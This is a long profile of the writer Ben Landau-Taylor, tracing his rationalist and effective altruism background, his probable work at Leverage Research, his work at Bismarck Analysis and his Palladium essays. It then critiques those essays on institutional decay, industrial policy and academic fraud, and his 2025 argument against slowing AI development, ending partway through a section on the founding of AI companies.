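# Ben Landau-Taylor: From Leverage Research to Bismarck Analysis and the Politics of AI

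## His career: the rationalist community, Leverage Research and Bismarck Analysis

Ben Landau-Taylor is an American writer on industry, institutions and political power. He has worked for Bismarck Analysis, a San Francisco consultancy that studies how institutions function. Since 2020 he has also published essays, mostly on industry, history and the decay of institutions, in *Palladium*, a magazine on governance and society. In January 2025 he published *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The essay argues against the campaign to slow the development of AI, and the people it criticised debated it at length. Some of them already knew him from a decade earlier, when he organised events for the rationalist community and effective altruism, two overlapping movements from which much of that campaign came.

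There is little public information about his life. His podcast introductions and magazine author page don't mention his education or any job before 2013. The best source for the years from 2012 to 2016 is a set of scattered remarks he made on an internet forum, usually while answering someone else's question.

### The rationalist community and effective altruism

The rationalist community grew from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and from LessWrong, the forum where his readers gathered. Its members try to reason better, using ideas from probability theory and the psychology of bias. Many came to believe early on that AI could end human life. Two nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area did much of the community's organised work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied how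 to make very capable AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on thinking techniques.

Effective altruism (EA) had other roots, among philosophers and donors who wanted to know which ways of helping people do the most good for the money. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* repeats the philosopher Peter Singer's formula that it "combines both the heart and the head." The two movements were brought together by a shared concern with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, with AI prominent among them. In March 2014 the organisers of EA's main conference told LessWrong readers, in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, that "rationality and existential risk reduction are part of the Effective Altruism movement" more than ever before.

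Landau-Taylor joined the rationalist community through LessWrong, where he posted as Ben_LandauTaylor. He later said he was properly a member from 2012 to about 2016 and did "a lot of community organizing" in that time. He started in Boston, where he met about a dozen good friends at LessWrong meetups and lived with several of them, and then moved to San Francisco. He estimated that about half of his main social circle there called themselves rationalists and that everyone in it took existential risk seriously. Two people he knew through LessWrong critiqued his fiction, one of them "Eliezer", who given the forum was almost certainly Yudkowsky. He practised speed-reading for half an hour a day and reported that after a couple of weeks he had doubled his pace without losing comprehension. He also helped with Schelling Day, a community holiday for talking about personal matters, and revised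 it using ideas from a book on "nonviolent communication".

In a forum discussion about how outsiders can judge experts, Landau-Taylor commented that many people seem to leave the job to the experts themselves, which only moves the problem. He offered two rough tests instead. An expert is probably reliable if he produces powerful, visible effects that other people cannot duplicate, as an engineer does by building bridges. A whole field is probably unreliable if its experts have split into many disagreeing camps, since at most one camp can be right; his example was nutrition. He conceded that the first test fails where a layman cannot judge the product, as in theoretical physics, and that the second is little help in judging any one person. The second is also cruder than he allowed, because experts in a field can quarrel loudly over a few open questions and agree on nearly everything else.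 The first is close to the standard he later applied to organisations, which was whether they still do the job they were built to do.

### The Effective Altruism Summits and his probable employer

Landau-Taylor, writing as Ben_LandauTaylor, said he applied for a CFAR workshop but ended up attending the Effective Altruism Summit instead. He wrote that the summit "is where I first met the team I work with," but did not name the team.

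Judging by his involvement in its EA Summits, Landau-Taylor very probably worked for Leverage Research, a nonprofit concerned with psychology and social change. He met his colleagues at the first Summit, a week-long gathering that Leverage organised and hosted in the Bay Area in the summer of 2013. Leverage also ran the second, in August 2014, which Landau-Taylor announced on the effective altruists' forum on 13 March of that year. A nearly identical notice went up on LessWrong, and when an applicant there complained of having waited about six weeks for an answer, he replied, "We're working on putting the guest list together." In another comment he warned a correspondent that he might be slow to write back because he was "currently staffing the EA Summit".

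That is still an inference. A commenter on his 2025 essay recalled that both Landau-Taylor and Samo Burja, the founder of Bismarck Analysis, "used to be around Leverage Research", which fits but is just as vague. Leverage was a loose collaboration spread over several organisations, so he could have been employed by Leverage itself, employed by a sister organisation, or attached to a single project. His title and departure date are unknown. The evidence supports only that he started in the second half of 2013 and worked on the 2014 Summit.

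*Four focus areas of effective altruism*, written a week after the first Summit, expressed pleasure at seeing "all major strands" of EA in one place. The groups attending included GiveWell, which evaluates charities; Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income; the careers advisers 80,000 Hours; an animal welfare group; and MIRI and CFAR from the rationalist side. For 2014 the organisers split the event into a weekend conference and a smaller, longer retreat, and selected from applicants because space was limited. In 2015 the Summit became EA Global, with meetings in San Francisco, Oxford and Melbourne. Landau-Taylor had therefore worked on the direct forerunner of the movement's main conference, when donors, animal advocates and people worried about AI were only beginning to think of themselves as one movement.

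### What Leverage Research was

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in January 2011. The fullest account of its first eight and a half years is the organisation's own draft history, which is also a reply to critics (Leverage Research, 2023). It describes three projects that ran at once. The first was an open research centre, which hired ambitious people and let them choose what to work on. The second was an attempt to start a cycle of human self-improvement, in which researchers would use what they learned about how people work to improve themselves, and in particular to get better at understanding people, so that each advance would speed up the next. The third was what the staff called "heroic responsibility", an attitude under which no problem in the world counted as too hard or as somebody else's business.

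Leverage's work on psychology began with Connection Theory, an account of human belief and action that Anders had worked out in 2008. Researchers used it to predict what would change a person's beliefs and behaviour and to design exercises that might change them. They drew "charts", diagrams of boxes and arrows that showed a person's beliefs and the goals behind them. In 2014 they added "belief reporting", an introspective method for checking whether one believes a statement or its negation. From then on, training people with such methods was Leverage's main business, and it turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on it. The staff thought the training worked, but their evidence was mostly their own introspection and the apparent improvement of colleagues. Leverage now distributes the methods so that outsiders can test them, which suggests that they were far from established.

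Leverage also looked at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across all kinds of thinking, but dropped it as a research focus before June 2014. It says it did so because the work was too risky. Landau-Taylor, who probably worked at Leverage, wrote his later essays on this subject.

Its other activity was building up effective altruism. Besides the two Summits, Leverage founded THINK (The High Impact Network), the first network of EA student groups. Anders said that Leverage was friendly to EA but not an EA organisation, and that it employed many effective altruists and let them run EA projects on work time. Leverage Research openly said that recruitment was one of its motives, along with doing good directly and helping the movement grow. The recruitment caused trouble when Leverage contributed staff and resources to the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme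 of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then hired 4 of the 18 fellows while EA leaders were struggling to hire the people they wanted.

Leverage was ambitious but small. It spent about $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016, and an associated body, the Institute for Philosophical Research, spent another $310,000. Leverage Research estimated that from January 2011 to June 2019 the nonprofit side cost $3.8 million, took about 140 person-years of work and had about 45 people at its peak. That is about $27,000 per person-year. The true cost was higher because the total excludes for-profit companies within the collaboration, which covered their own costs.

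### Criticism, collapse and Leverage's reply

From April 2012 Leverage kept much of its research confidential, both for privacy and because it feared that somebody might misuse a powerful technique for changing people. Outsiders saw a group of confident full-time staff who had published very little, and by the late 2010s critics within EA were asking what it had achieved in most of a decade. Anders apologised for the lack of openness. He said that Leverage had tried harder to explain itself in 2011 and 2012, failed to make people understand, and then decided to get on with the research.

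In 2018 some of the researchers began psychological work that Leverage calls intention research. Divisions between teams grew, and some of the people involved seemed to be suffering ill effects. In June 2019 Anders, as executive director, dissolved the collaboration with one month's notice to staff. Leverage Research attributed the failure to intention research, a breakdown of coordination among teams that had grown apart, and poor management. It said Anders could recruit, raise money and drive research, but had "little skill or experience with management".

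In 2021, Leverage held an inquiry in response to a former member's account of serious psychological harm between 2017 and 2019. The inquiry concluded that most people's experience had been positive, but that three to five of the roughly 45 members had had very negative experiences. It also identified seven mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom and too high a tolerance for conflict. Leverage accepted that the former member's bad experiences were genuine but disputed much of the substance of the account. Because Leverage was investigating itself, it may have undercounted the people it hurt, but even its own estimate is 7 to 11 per cent of members.

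Leverage's history does not mention Landau-Taylor at all. These complaints are also concentrated in the last two years of the collaboration, while the work traceable to him dates from 2014.

After 2019 a smaller Leverage turned to the history of science, beginning with early research on electricity, and to distributing its old psychological methods. It also put more effort into public relations. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a long-standing member of the effective altruism community who had joined the staff to help with communications, wrote a long post for that community about Leverage's past, its mistakes in dealing with effective altruists, and what they could expect from it in future.

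### Bismarck Analysis

Landau-Taylor's next known employer was Bismarck Analysis. Its founder and president is Samo Burja, a Slovenian political theorist, according to *Samo Burja*, a profile published by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. The profile describes the business as political risk consulting, specializing in "institutional analysis for clients in North America and Europe". The firm advises clients on how institutions work, who holds power in them and how to design them. It draws on sociological research by Burja and his team over the previous decade, including Burja's Great Founder Theory, which holds that working institutions are rare and that exceptional founders build them. The profile gives no founding date for the firm.

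Landau-Taylor was on Bismarck Analysis's staff by early 2021. That March, host Will Jarvis introduced him on Narratives Podcast's *Industrial Policy, Innovation, and Decline with Ben Landau-Taylor* (2021) as a "Senior Analyst at Bismark Analytics", getting the firm's name slightly wrong. Futurati Podcast's *Ben Landau-Taylor on social technology, institutions, and the future*, from about the same time, describes him as a senior researcher there working on "power, industry, economics, and social dynamics".

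The evidence does not support descriptions of Landau-Taylor as a co-founder of Bismarck. Burja's profile lists only one founder. Two podcasts, roughly a year apart, introduced Landau-Taylor only as holding a senior research post, although a guest would have had good reason to mention starting the company. He may well have joined early, as a colleague rather than a founder, and if he and Burja already knew each other from Leverage, he may have been part of the "team" whose research the firm took over.

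His work for paying clients is private, as is usual in consulting, so this report has to rely on his essays and interviews instead. It is unclear whether he still works at Bismarck. The note under his January 2025 essay on AI listed the firm as his employer, but the note under an April 2026 essay did not. There could be many reasons for the omission, and neither he nor the firm appears to have announced a departure.

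### Palladium

The American Governance Foundation publishes *Palladium*, a magazine founded in 2018 whose stated theme is "governance futurism". Its founding editor is Wolf Tivy. The foundation is separate from Burja's consultancy, Bismarck Analysis, though readers sometimes take the magazine for part of his business. The magazine and the consultancy share writers, including Burja, and in October 2026 *Palladium* was selling tickets to his lecture in San Francisco on why civilisations collapse.

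Landau-Taylor's first article there, written with Oberon Dixon-Luinenburg, appeared on 12 February 2020 and discussed how governments in countries such as South Korea had directed industrialisation. Six days later Tivy interviewed the pair for Palladium's *How to Build Industrial Sovereignty* (2020), an episode of the magazine's podcast that discussed the importance of machine tools. His author page, Palladium's *Ben Landau-Taylor*, lists eleven pieces up to October 2026. Three appeared in the first four years, including a 2023 article with Burja on how knowledge of the past decays. Eight have followed since August 2024, on subjects including academic fraud, economic depressions, archaeology, the philanthropy of the rich and AI. The most recent is about a visit to a reformist political party in Brazil. Only two of the eleven are mainly about fear of technological catastrophe.

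He also writes a free newsletter at benlandautaylor.com, under the motto "Investigating power, society, and industry". The newsletter directory Reletter listed 36 issues as of about March 2025. Some only point to his *Palladium* articles, while others are separate pieces, including one on the Christmas truce of 1914 and the text of a talk on economic progress in medieval China. He gave that talk at the 2024 Progress Conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that belongs to the same organisation as LessWrong.

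Landau-Taylor was still close to the people he was about to criticise. When a LessWrong reader asked about his background after the AI essay came out, he replied as Ben_LandauTaylor that he was "still friends with a bunch of people here" and could write the history of their movement only because he had watched it develop and taken part in its early stages.

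## His account of how institutions and industries rise and decay

Most of Landau-Taylor's essays are based on Great Founder Theory, which Samo Burja described in a long manuscript he put online in 2020. The theory is meant to explain why a few organisations do their jobs very well, most do not, and the good ones seldom stay good.

### Great Founder Theory

The sequence begins with a founder who understands unusually well how to get people to work together. He builds a functional institution, meaning one that does its intended job, and often has to invent ways to run it, which Burja calls "social technology". Burja thinks functional institutions are rare. In *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, a chapter he also posted on LessWrong, he claims that within any type of institution some organisations outperform the others by orders of magnitude.

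Other people then copy the successful institution. They can see its titles, departments and procedures, but the founder's reasons for them are mostly unwritten, so the copies work only as well as those visible features allow. A new university can adopt the gowns and examinations of an old one without acquiring whatever made the old one good at research.

Eventually the founder retires or dies. His successor needs power, meaning control of the organisation, and the skill to steer it and redesign it when conditions change. If he has power without skill, he can keep the routines going but cannot repair them. Skill alone lets him see problems that he has no power to fix. Burja thinks successors rarely inherit both. The organisation usually survives anyway, because it has money, prestige and staff who depend on it, and it can go on for decades after it has stopped doing its job.

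One LessWrong reader found the chapter's points interesting but "sorely lacking positive and negative examples". Another, who liked it, complained that Burja made many bold claims in quick succession and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. Under a related post, *Great Founder Theory*, readers argued about how much individuals matter. One suggested that broad historical forces may create a role while the person who fills it still affects the outcome. That claim is much easier to defend than Burja's. The theory also risks being circular, because people usually recognise a great founder by the success of what he founded, and unless they can spot the skill beforehand, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

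Landau-Taylor adopts the whole sequence and its vocabulary. For example, when a student reporter from a family of prominent journalists helped bring down the president of Stanford University, he called it "successful dynastic skill transfer". He adds questions about the society around the founder: what makes a country tolerate founders, what only a government can build, and what should happen to organisations that have already decayed.

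### His method and the claim of American decline

The hosts of the Futurati Podcast asked Landau-Taylor how anyone can find principles of social life when every period is different and nobody can run experiments. He answered that he studies many periods, because some patterns have held only since the 1970s, some since the printing press, and some for all of human history. Someone who studied only the last fifty years could not tell these apart. Once he has a theory of how a process works, he tests it on new cases.

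He distrusts most numbers in social science. A mathematical model, he argued, needs measurements that are very precise relative to the effect being modeled. Fertility rates in different groups meet this standard because researchers know what they are counting, but scores for how democratic a country is do not. If two competent raters would differ by ten points on such a score, a three-point change means nothing.

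Testing a theory on new cases is sensible, but the test is weak when the same person chooses the case, already knows how it ended and decides whether it fits. A story of rise and decay will fit almost any organisation that has lasted a century. Naming in advance some cases that could count against the theory would be a stronger test, but Landau-Taylor seldom does this in his essays.

When asked whether America was in decline, Landau-Taylor emphatically said yes. He said the country had gone through several periods of institution-building, each followed by a long decline in which the institutions came to serve purposes they were not designed for. Americans now live within the framework of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. He thought a fourth rebuilding might give the country some more decades, and that without one it might slowly slide into irrelevance.

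This argument applies Great Founder Theory to a country instead of a company, and it is very hard to check. *The origins of state capacity*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, points out that researchers often make the mistake of measuring a government's abilities by the results those abilities should produce, such as income per head. By that measure, the United States has improved greatly since the 1930s, so Landau-Taylor must mean that it is doing worse than it could have done, which nobody can observe directly.

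### How countries and founders build industries

In *How State Capacity Drives Industrialization* (2020), Landau-Taylor and Oberon Dixon-Luinenburg, a systems engineer, argue that every wealthy country except Britain industrialised under the direction of its government. They reason that industries depend on one another. A car factory needs steel, trained workers, finance and machine tools to cut and shape metal parts, and each may be unprofitable until the rest exist. A company like Ford can transform its own industry, but they think only a state can create many industries in the right order.

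Their main case is South Korea. After Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, his government arrested 51 prominent businessmen for "illicit profiteering" and released them once they had promised to donate their property whenever the nation needed it. One was Ku Inhoe, founder of the company now called LG. Ku wanted to build a textile factory, but the government wanted cable. An officer summoned him in April 1962, and about ten days later his company had a $2.95 million loan contract with a West German firm. Hyundai built the first all-Korean car in 1975, and the state encouraged it to make machine tools as well. By 2020 South Korea was producing slightly more machine tools than the United States, which has over six times as many people.

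The two writers use machine tools as a measure of industrial strength that a government cannot fake, and as evidence for their account of decline. Britain invented the first machine tools, but by 2020 it made about 1 per cent of the world's output. The United States dominated production in 1945, then let its German and Japanese allies take much of its home market.

Economic historians disagree about the general lesson. Ogilvie (2022), in *State Capacity and Economic Growth*, examined state spending between about 1500 and 1850, including spending on industrial policy, and concluded that history does not show that we should build a capacious state. Her period ends before Korea, Japan or even Germany industrialised, so she answers only part of the argument. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, are more favourable and explain how a high-capacity state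 can improve material prosperity. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, treat politics and state capacity as constraints on what industrial policy can achieve, but add in their abstract that government failure is not a necessary feature of it.

All this gives decent support to the view that state direction can work. Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg make the stronger claim that industrialisation requires it, but the failures they cite are less persuasive than the successes. Brazil and India also had industrial policies. They blame the poor results there on contradictory and badly coordinated policies, but offer no way to measure coordination apart from the results.

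*New Industries Come From Crazy People* (2021) argues that a government can import an industry that exists elsewhere, but inventing one takes a different sort of person. Landau-Taylor compares two men who led the same business. Thomas Edison, a self-taught telegraph operator, developed the light bulb and the public power plant, then handed over the power company and went on to the phonograph, motion pictures and expensive failures in mining and cement. The company became General Electric. Owen Young, a lawyer who was brilliant at dealing with suppliers, unions and governments, became its chairman in 1922 and helped make it a household name. Landau-Taylor thinks that Young could not have built the first power plant, and that Edison would have been a terrible choice to look after it for forty years.

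Landau-Taylor argues that most societies suppress people like Edison. He concedes that the instinct is "not completely wrong", since such people do upset the lives of others, but the important thing is whether a country puts up with them. Italians ignored and mocked Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer; an official marked one of his requests for support with the name of an insane asylum. Marconi moved to Britain in 1896, and the British government backed him even though radio threatened the country's interest in the transatlantic telegraph cable.

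The Marconi case is good evidence because it shows the same man in different countries. The claim about temperament is weaker, because Landau-Taylor looks at founders who succeeded and finds most of them "a bit nuts", but does not count the eccentrics who failed. University of Groningen's *Do narcissistic CEOs really foster radical innovation* reports that narcissistic chief executives concentrate more than others on refining what their firms already do, and less on searching for something new. Narcissism is only one kind of oddness, and many chief executives are not founders, so the finding counts more against the popular image of the mad inventor than against Landau-Taylor's argument about tolerance.

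### Universities as a decayed institution

Landau-Taylor's harshest account of decay concerns science. In *The Academic Culture of Fraud* (2024), he argues that universities have kept their privileges while largely giving up the pursuit of truth that justified them.

He begins with a 2006 paper in *Nature* by Sylvain Lesné and seven co-authors, which linked a protein assembly to memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. About 2,300 papers cited it, and American government support for related studies rose from near zero to $287 million in 2021. In 2022 the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag discovered that someone had doctored the images. Lesné's co-authors all eventually agreed to retract the paper, but he did not. Landau-Taylor suspects that Lesné doctored the images but admits there is no hard proof. The University of Minnesota, which employed Lesné, closed a review of two images without finding misconduct.

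In his account, a striking result brings grants and promotion at once, while exposure for fraud is rare and may take twenty years. Doctoral students who refuse to cheat tend to leave quietly, so those who remain are more tolerant of cheating. He contrasts this with finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. He suggests similar bounties for exposing fraud in medical research, and prison for hundreds of offenders. He doubts that universities will accept such measures and puts more hope in independent researchers online. As a precedent, he cites the natural philosophers of the 1500s to the early 1700s, who did much of their best work in private correspondence.

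Some academics describe the incentives similarly. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025), on a statistics blog at Columbia University, presents a researcher named Ziani's argument that people who cut corners set a standard of output that careful scientists can never meet. Murray, in *The quiet crisis in academic publishing*, also reports fraud on an unprecedented scale, but traces it to rankings and publication counts and cites experts who think punishment alone will not fix it. Landau-Taylor accepts that the institutions create the temptation but blames the professors for giving in.

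He overstates the rest. He says universities never seriously punish fraud without heavy pressure from journalists, prosecutors or other powerful outsiders. Yet Harvard placed Francesca Gino, the business professor in the Ziani case, on leave in 2023 after bloggers privately gave it their evidence, and it revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing. According to the James G. Martin Center, an American group that studies higher education, Max Bazerman tried to find out who had fabricated the data in a paper on honesty he wrote with Gino and others, and he published a book about the affair. Landau-Taylor also cites evidence that the share of European biomedical papers later retracted rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021. Better detection would produce the same rise, so by his own rule about loose measurements he should not rely on it.

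The harm to patients is also uncertain. Landau-Taylor thinks the *Nature* paper probably delayed treatment for tens of millions of people. But by the time he published this claim, American regulators had approved three drugs aimed at amyloid, the protein the paper studied, and there was clear evidence that two of them modestly slow the disease. Much of the research on amyloid evidently did not depend on that paper.

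His interest in lost knowledge goes beyond universities. In July 2025 he argued in Palladium that future civilisations are unlikely to practise archaeology, which he considers almost unique to the modern West. By that October he was running Ammonite Inscription Company, which preserves present-day writing for the distant future, according to the author's note under *Why the New Leisure Class Enjoys Activism and Philanthropy* (2025).

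### A worked example: the case for depressions

In *Industrial Greatness Requires Economic Depressions*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that governments should let large failing companies die, even if this causes severe slumps.

He starts with General Motors, which went bankrupt after the 2008 crash, when it had 88,000 employees in the United States. The Treasury lent it $50 billion and preserved about three-quarters of those jobs. Landau-Taylor grants that without this and similar rescues the slump would have been far worse, at least in the short run, but he criticizes what followed. GM returned to profit, but younger companies made the major advances. Electric vehicles made up only 4.2 per cent of GM's sales in 2024, and it closed its self-driving taxi business the same year.

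The theory behind such rescues comes from John Maynard Keynes, who showed how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment and why government spending can help, but who assumed a fixed level of technology. Landau-Taylor accepts Keynes's conclusion where technology is fixed, but he rejects that assumption as a guide to long-run policy because better technology is what made people rich. American output per head in 1900 was about $10,000 in 2024 dollars. Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, now spends about $9,000 on each person enrolled. He admits that comparisons across centuries are shoddy, and this one also treats spending on modern medicine as if it were ordinary income, but the gap in wealth is real enough.

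The core of the argument comes from Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described progress as "creative destruction", in which new industries ruin old ones. Landau-Taylor adds that firms in the same business differ enormously, as Boeing and SpaceX do. He argues that competition improves an economy mainly by selecting among firms, since many managers will make bad decisions under any amount of pressure. Weak firms fail more often than strong ones in a depression, which frees their engineers, buildings and machine tools for better use. The years from about 1850 to 1945 had the worst depressions and, he says, the fastest technological progress in history. He concludes that the state should let firms fail and spend its money on the people who lose their jobs.

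This is his best-constructed economic argument, and economists have made parts of it. Schnabl, in *The economy needs the creative destruction of a recession*, also blames stimulus for keeping "zombie" companies alive, while acknowledging that the conventional view favours preventing recessions. Morck, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, collects evidence for the idea that cycles of mania and crash underlie the prosperity of market economies. But Morck's reasoning depends on the wide benefits of innovation, which a mania may help to pay for, so it supports the value of booms more than the value of slumps.

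Landau-Taylor is wrong to suggest that economists mostly overlook the differences between firms. Égert explains in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon* that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work that puts the entry, exit and replacement of firms into a formal model of growth. An economist can accept that model and still defend stimulus, because a slump also destroys good firms that have merely run out of cash.

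His own favourite examples, SpaceX and Tesla, illustrate the danger, since both came close to bankruptcy in 2008. A $1.6 billion NASA contract that December helped save SpaceX, and Tesla borrowed $465 million from the Department of Energy in 2010. A firm can be precarious because it is badly run or because it is young and attempting something difficult, and a depression can bankrupt either kind. Landau-Taylor favours state support for infant industries, which would cover some of these cases, but then the government is again choosing which firms survive.

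The historical correlation is also loose. By his count, the United States had no historically significant depression between the New Deal and 1973, yet container ships and the refrigerated transport of natural gas, both on his list of technologies that made people prosperous, date from the 1950s.

### How movements gain and use power

Landau-Taylor also looks for function beneath form in politics. In his leisure-class essay, he revives the economist Thorstein Veblen's 1899 argument that the rich display their standing through honourable activities that produce no wealth. They can also pay others to do these activities, as a medieval lord kept knights and jesters. Landau-Taylor thinks activism now fills this role. Donors support the activists, who train future officeholders, bring lawsuits that change how government agencies work, and write bills that friendly legislators pass unaltered. He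 regards these people as a governing class and thinks most of them are sincere.

His main example is Michael Bloomberg, who has given $21 billion to nonprofits. In a 1997 autobiography, Bloomberg looked forward to his children using the family foundation to advance science and "shape the political process". One frank billionaire is weak evidence for the motives of a class, but the passage does show that at least one large donor saw giving as a form of power. Landau-Taylor's more original point is that activism replaced the old aristocratic ideal after the First World War because it offered a respected role to people at every level of wealth, including those with no money. He adds that funding networks formed in the next decade may also prove historically important, as those of Carnegie and Vanderbilt did.

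Wallace-Wells (2024), in *Loaded*, a *New Yorker* article, reports a finding that conflicts with the idea of a leisure class. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny noticed around 2000 that people with higher incomes worked harder, and that busyness had become their badge of honour. Landau-Taylor's definition is compatible with this finding, since a donor who rushes between charity boards still counts as leisured if the work produces no goods. But such a broad definition makes the theory difficult to refute.

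According to Palladium's summary, Landau-Taylor's October 2026 report on the Brazilian reformists, "Lose, and Lose, and Lose, and Win", argues that, judging by history, they might take longer than expected to win power. He may have been observing the Mission Party, whose chairman wrote in *Our Master Plan to Build Brazil Anew* (2026) that it was building a political machine from the ground up, independent of outsiders, and believed it could win that year's general elections.

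## How he came to criticise the campaign to slow AI

By his own account, Landau-Taylor had doubts about the campaign before it had much influence. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls asking "a couple of top Rationalist leaders" in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected their warnings about AI to help when the warnings might inspire people to build it faster. He says both already knew this "arms race" argument and agreed that they might make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits outweighed the risk or seemed especially interested in the question.

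The only source for these conversations is his memory, more than a decade later. He says the worry was common at the time, and at least one LessWrong reader said in 2025 that they had kept quiet about AI in public partly because of it. He did not break with the movement over it. In 2014 he helped run the EA Summit, and his forum jokes, posted as Ben_LandauTaylor, were affectionate. One joked that MIRI's researchers could not say how many of them it takes to screw in a lightbulb because the question was dangerously ambiguous.

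He now sees one mistake in the old argument. He and his friends had imagined safety researchers rushing to beat a foreign project, as in the Space Race, but instead American companies competed with each other for profit.

### His doubts about the danger

The people he criticises fear that AI will become a superintelligence, surpassing human thinking in every field, and then pursue whatever goals its makers gave it. Unless those goals match human values almost exactly, they expect it to wipe out humanity while pursuing them. Landau-Taylor lists the premises behind this fear. Superintelligence must be possible and practical to build, nearly all-powerful by human standards, and dangerous by default. Aligning it, which means giving it the right goals, must be possible through a very difficult engineering effort. Current research methods must be able to produce it, and chatbots must be a major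 step towards it.

He rates these premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", without saying which is which. His position is therefore unclear, because the case for imminent danger needs nearly all of them, and one very unlikely premise could undermine it. He leaves the question there because he thinks the campaign would fail even if every premise were true. But he accepts that the arguments are strong enough to justify technical research on the problem.

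### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Landau-Taylor says there is no good argument for any particular date for AGI. He argues that people who expect it within five or ten years mostly rely on the intuitions of technologists who agree with them, and that such intuitions have not predicted past breakthroughs. A forecast stated as a probability distribution still needs reasons to support it. He thinks the movement's leaders are more careful than their followers, and notes that Yudkowsky rejects timelines altogether. In 2021, however, Yudkowsky conceded that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050.

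Ben Pace opened a LessWrong discussion under the essay's title, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He disagreed with many parts of the essay but could not easily recall a better one by an outsider. The passage on timelines drew the harshest criticism. One commenter, who respected Landau-Taylor and expected AGI later than many on the forum, thought it was among the worst things Landau-Taylor had written because he demanded proof that AGI was near but none that it was far away.

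Landau-Taylor also breaks his own rule when he discusses Yudkowsky's plan to halt AI research until biotechnology can produce people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, who could then build AI safely. He calls the plan impossible to carry out but grants that it would at least help if all its assumptions were true, which he says of no other political proposal. Even on absurdly optimistic assumptions, he estimates that the technology would take 25 years to develop and the children another 25 to grow up. He thinks a century or several centuries is more likely. The commenter offered to bet against him and reasonably asked where that estimate came from.

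Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought his view of timelines was close to Yudkowsky's, but wanted more on how to act when approaching a cliff at an unknown distance. A third reader pointed out that asteroid defences are worth building even if nobody knows when an asteroid will hit. Some supporters of a pause share Landau-Taylor's impatience with timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to choose plans that do not depend on the latest forecast, and its author thinks a pause is one of them. To reject that argument for a pause, Landau-Taylor has to show that delaying AI would not make the outcome better.

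### Delay in a time of decline

Landau-Taylor bases this argument on his theory of institutions. He thinks Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. While this decline continues, a delay of five or ten years would leave a less capable government to handle AGI. Over longer periods institutions recover and decay again, so an arbitrary delay could move AGI into a better period or a worse one. Anyone who wants to change the date would need to know both when AGI is due and how institutions will change, and he says the supporters of a pause know neither.

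The most damaging reply to the essay came from a LessWrong commenter, who wrote that most people who want to buy time want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Landau-Taylor mentions the race between research that makes AI more powerful and research that aligns it, but argues only about institutions. Since he thinks the technical research is worth doing, he needs to explain why more years of it would not help. Posting as Ben_LandauTaylor, he told the forum that he had answered the top comments at length on his blog.

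The commenters disagreed about how useful the extra time would be. One put the chance of success at perhaps 25 per cent even with a hundred years to work, because the past decade had produced so little. Another found that decade encouraging, and guessed that twenty years of spending on the whole field came to less than one year's budget at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace disputes the usual objections to slowing down, including the idea that safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives. If that idea is right, a pause today would help much less than a pause at the last moment.

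On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a reader who accepted much of the critique defended delay on other grounds, arguing that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them.

A person who hosts meetings for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, accused Landau-Taylor of criticising the group without attending its open sessions. The host argued that a treaty would require monitoring, negotiation and an informed public, and that a society with those things would be better placed to deal with AI. This argument answers him on his own terms because it is a plan for better institutions, but it assumes that the campaign can create them, which he would dispute.

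### Whether the movement would use power well

Delay might still make sense if the campaigners could take power in the meantime and use it wisely. Landau-Taylor thinks they may well gain power, since organised young ideologues often do after decades of effort. He points to Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist who became head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American security establishment. In 2023 RAND received $10.5 million for work on AI governance from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism.

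Landau-Taylor does not think rationalists or effective altruists would govern AI better than anyone else. The rationalists once hoped that training in reasoning would make them unusually competent, but it did not, and he says they had dropped the idea by about 2017. Effective altruists thought themselves unusually benevolent until 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, their second-largest donor, was arrested for fraud.

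The campaigners also don't agree on a programme. Landau-Taylor says they agree only that somebody should slow AI down. Some want the law to require safety tests, while others say such tests give false reassurance. Some want export controls against China, and others want a treaty with it.

A LessWrong commenter replied that even this was an exaggeration. The commenter said that most of the policy organisations, as distinct from the protest groups, want openness about AI development, more safety research and preparation for international agreements, all of which could be useful even if they don't change when AGI arrives. The correction is fair, because Landau-Taylor lists research institutes together with PauseAI, and his argument against delay does not apply to a rule that makes companies disclose what they are building.

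### The founding of the AI companies

The essay's strongest part is its history. DeepMind was the earliest of today's leading AI companies. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important rationalist donor, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and co-founded OpenAI months later.

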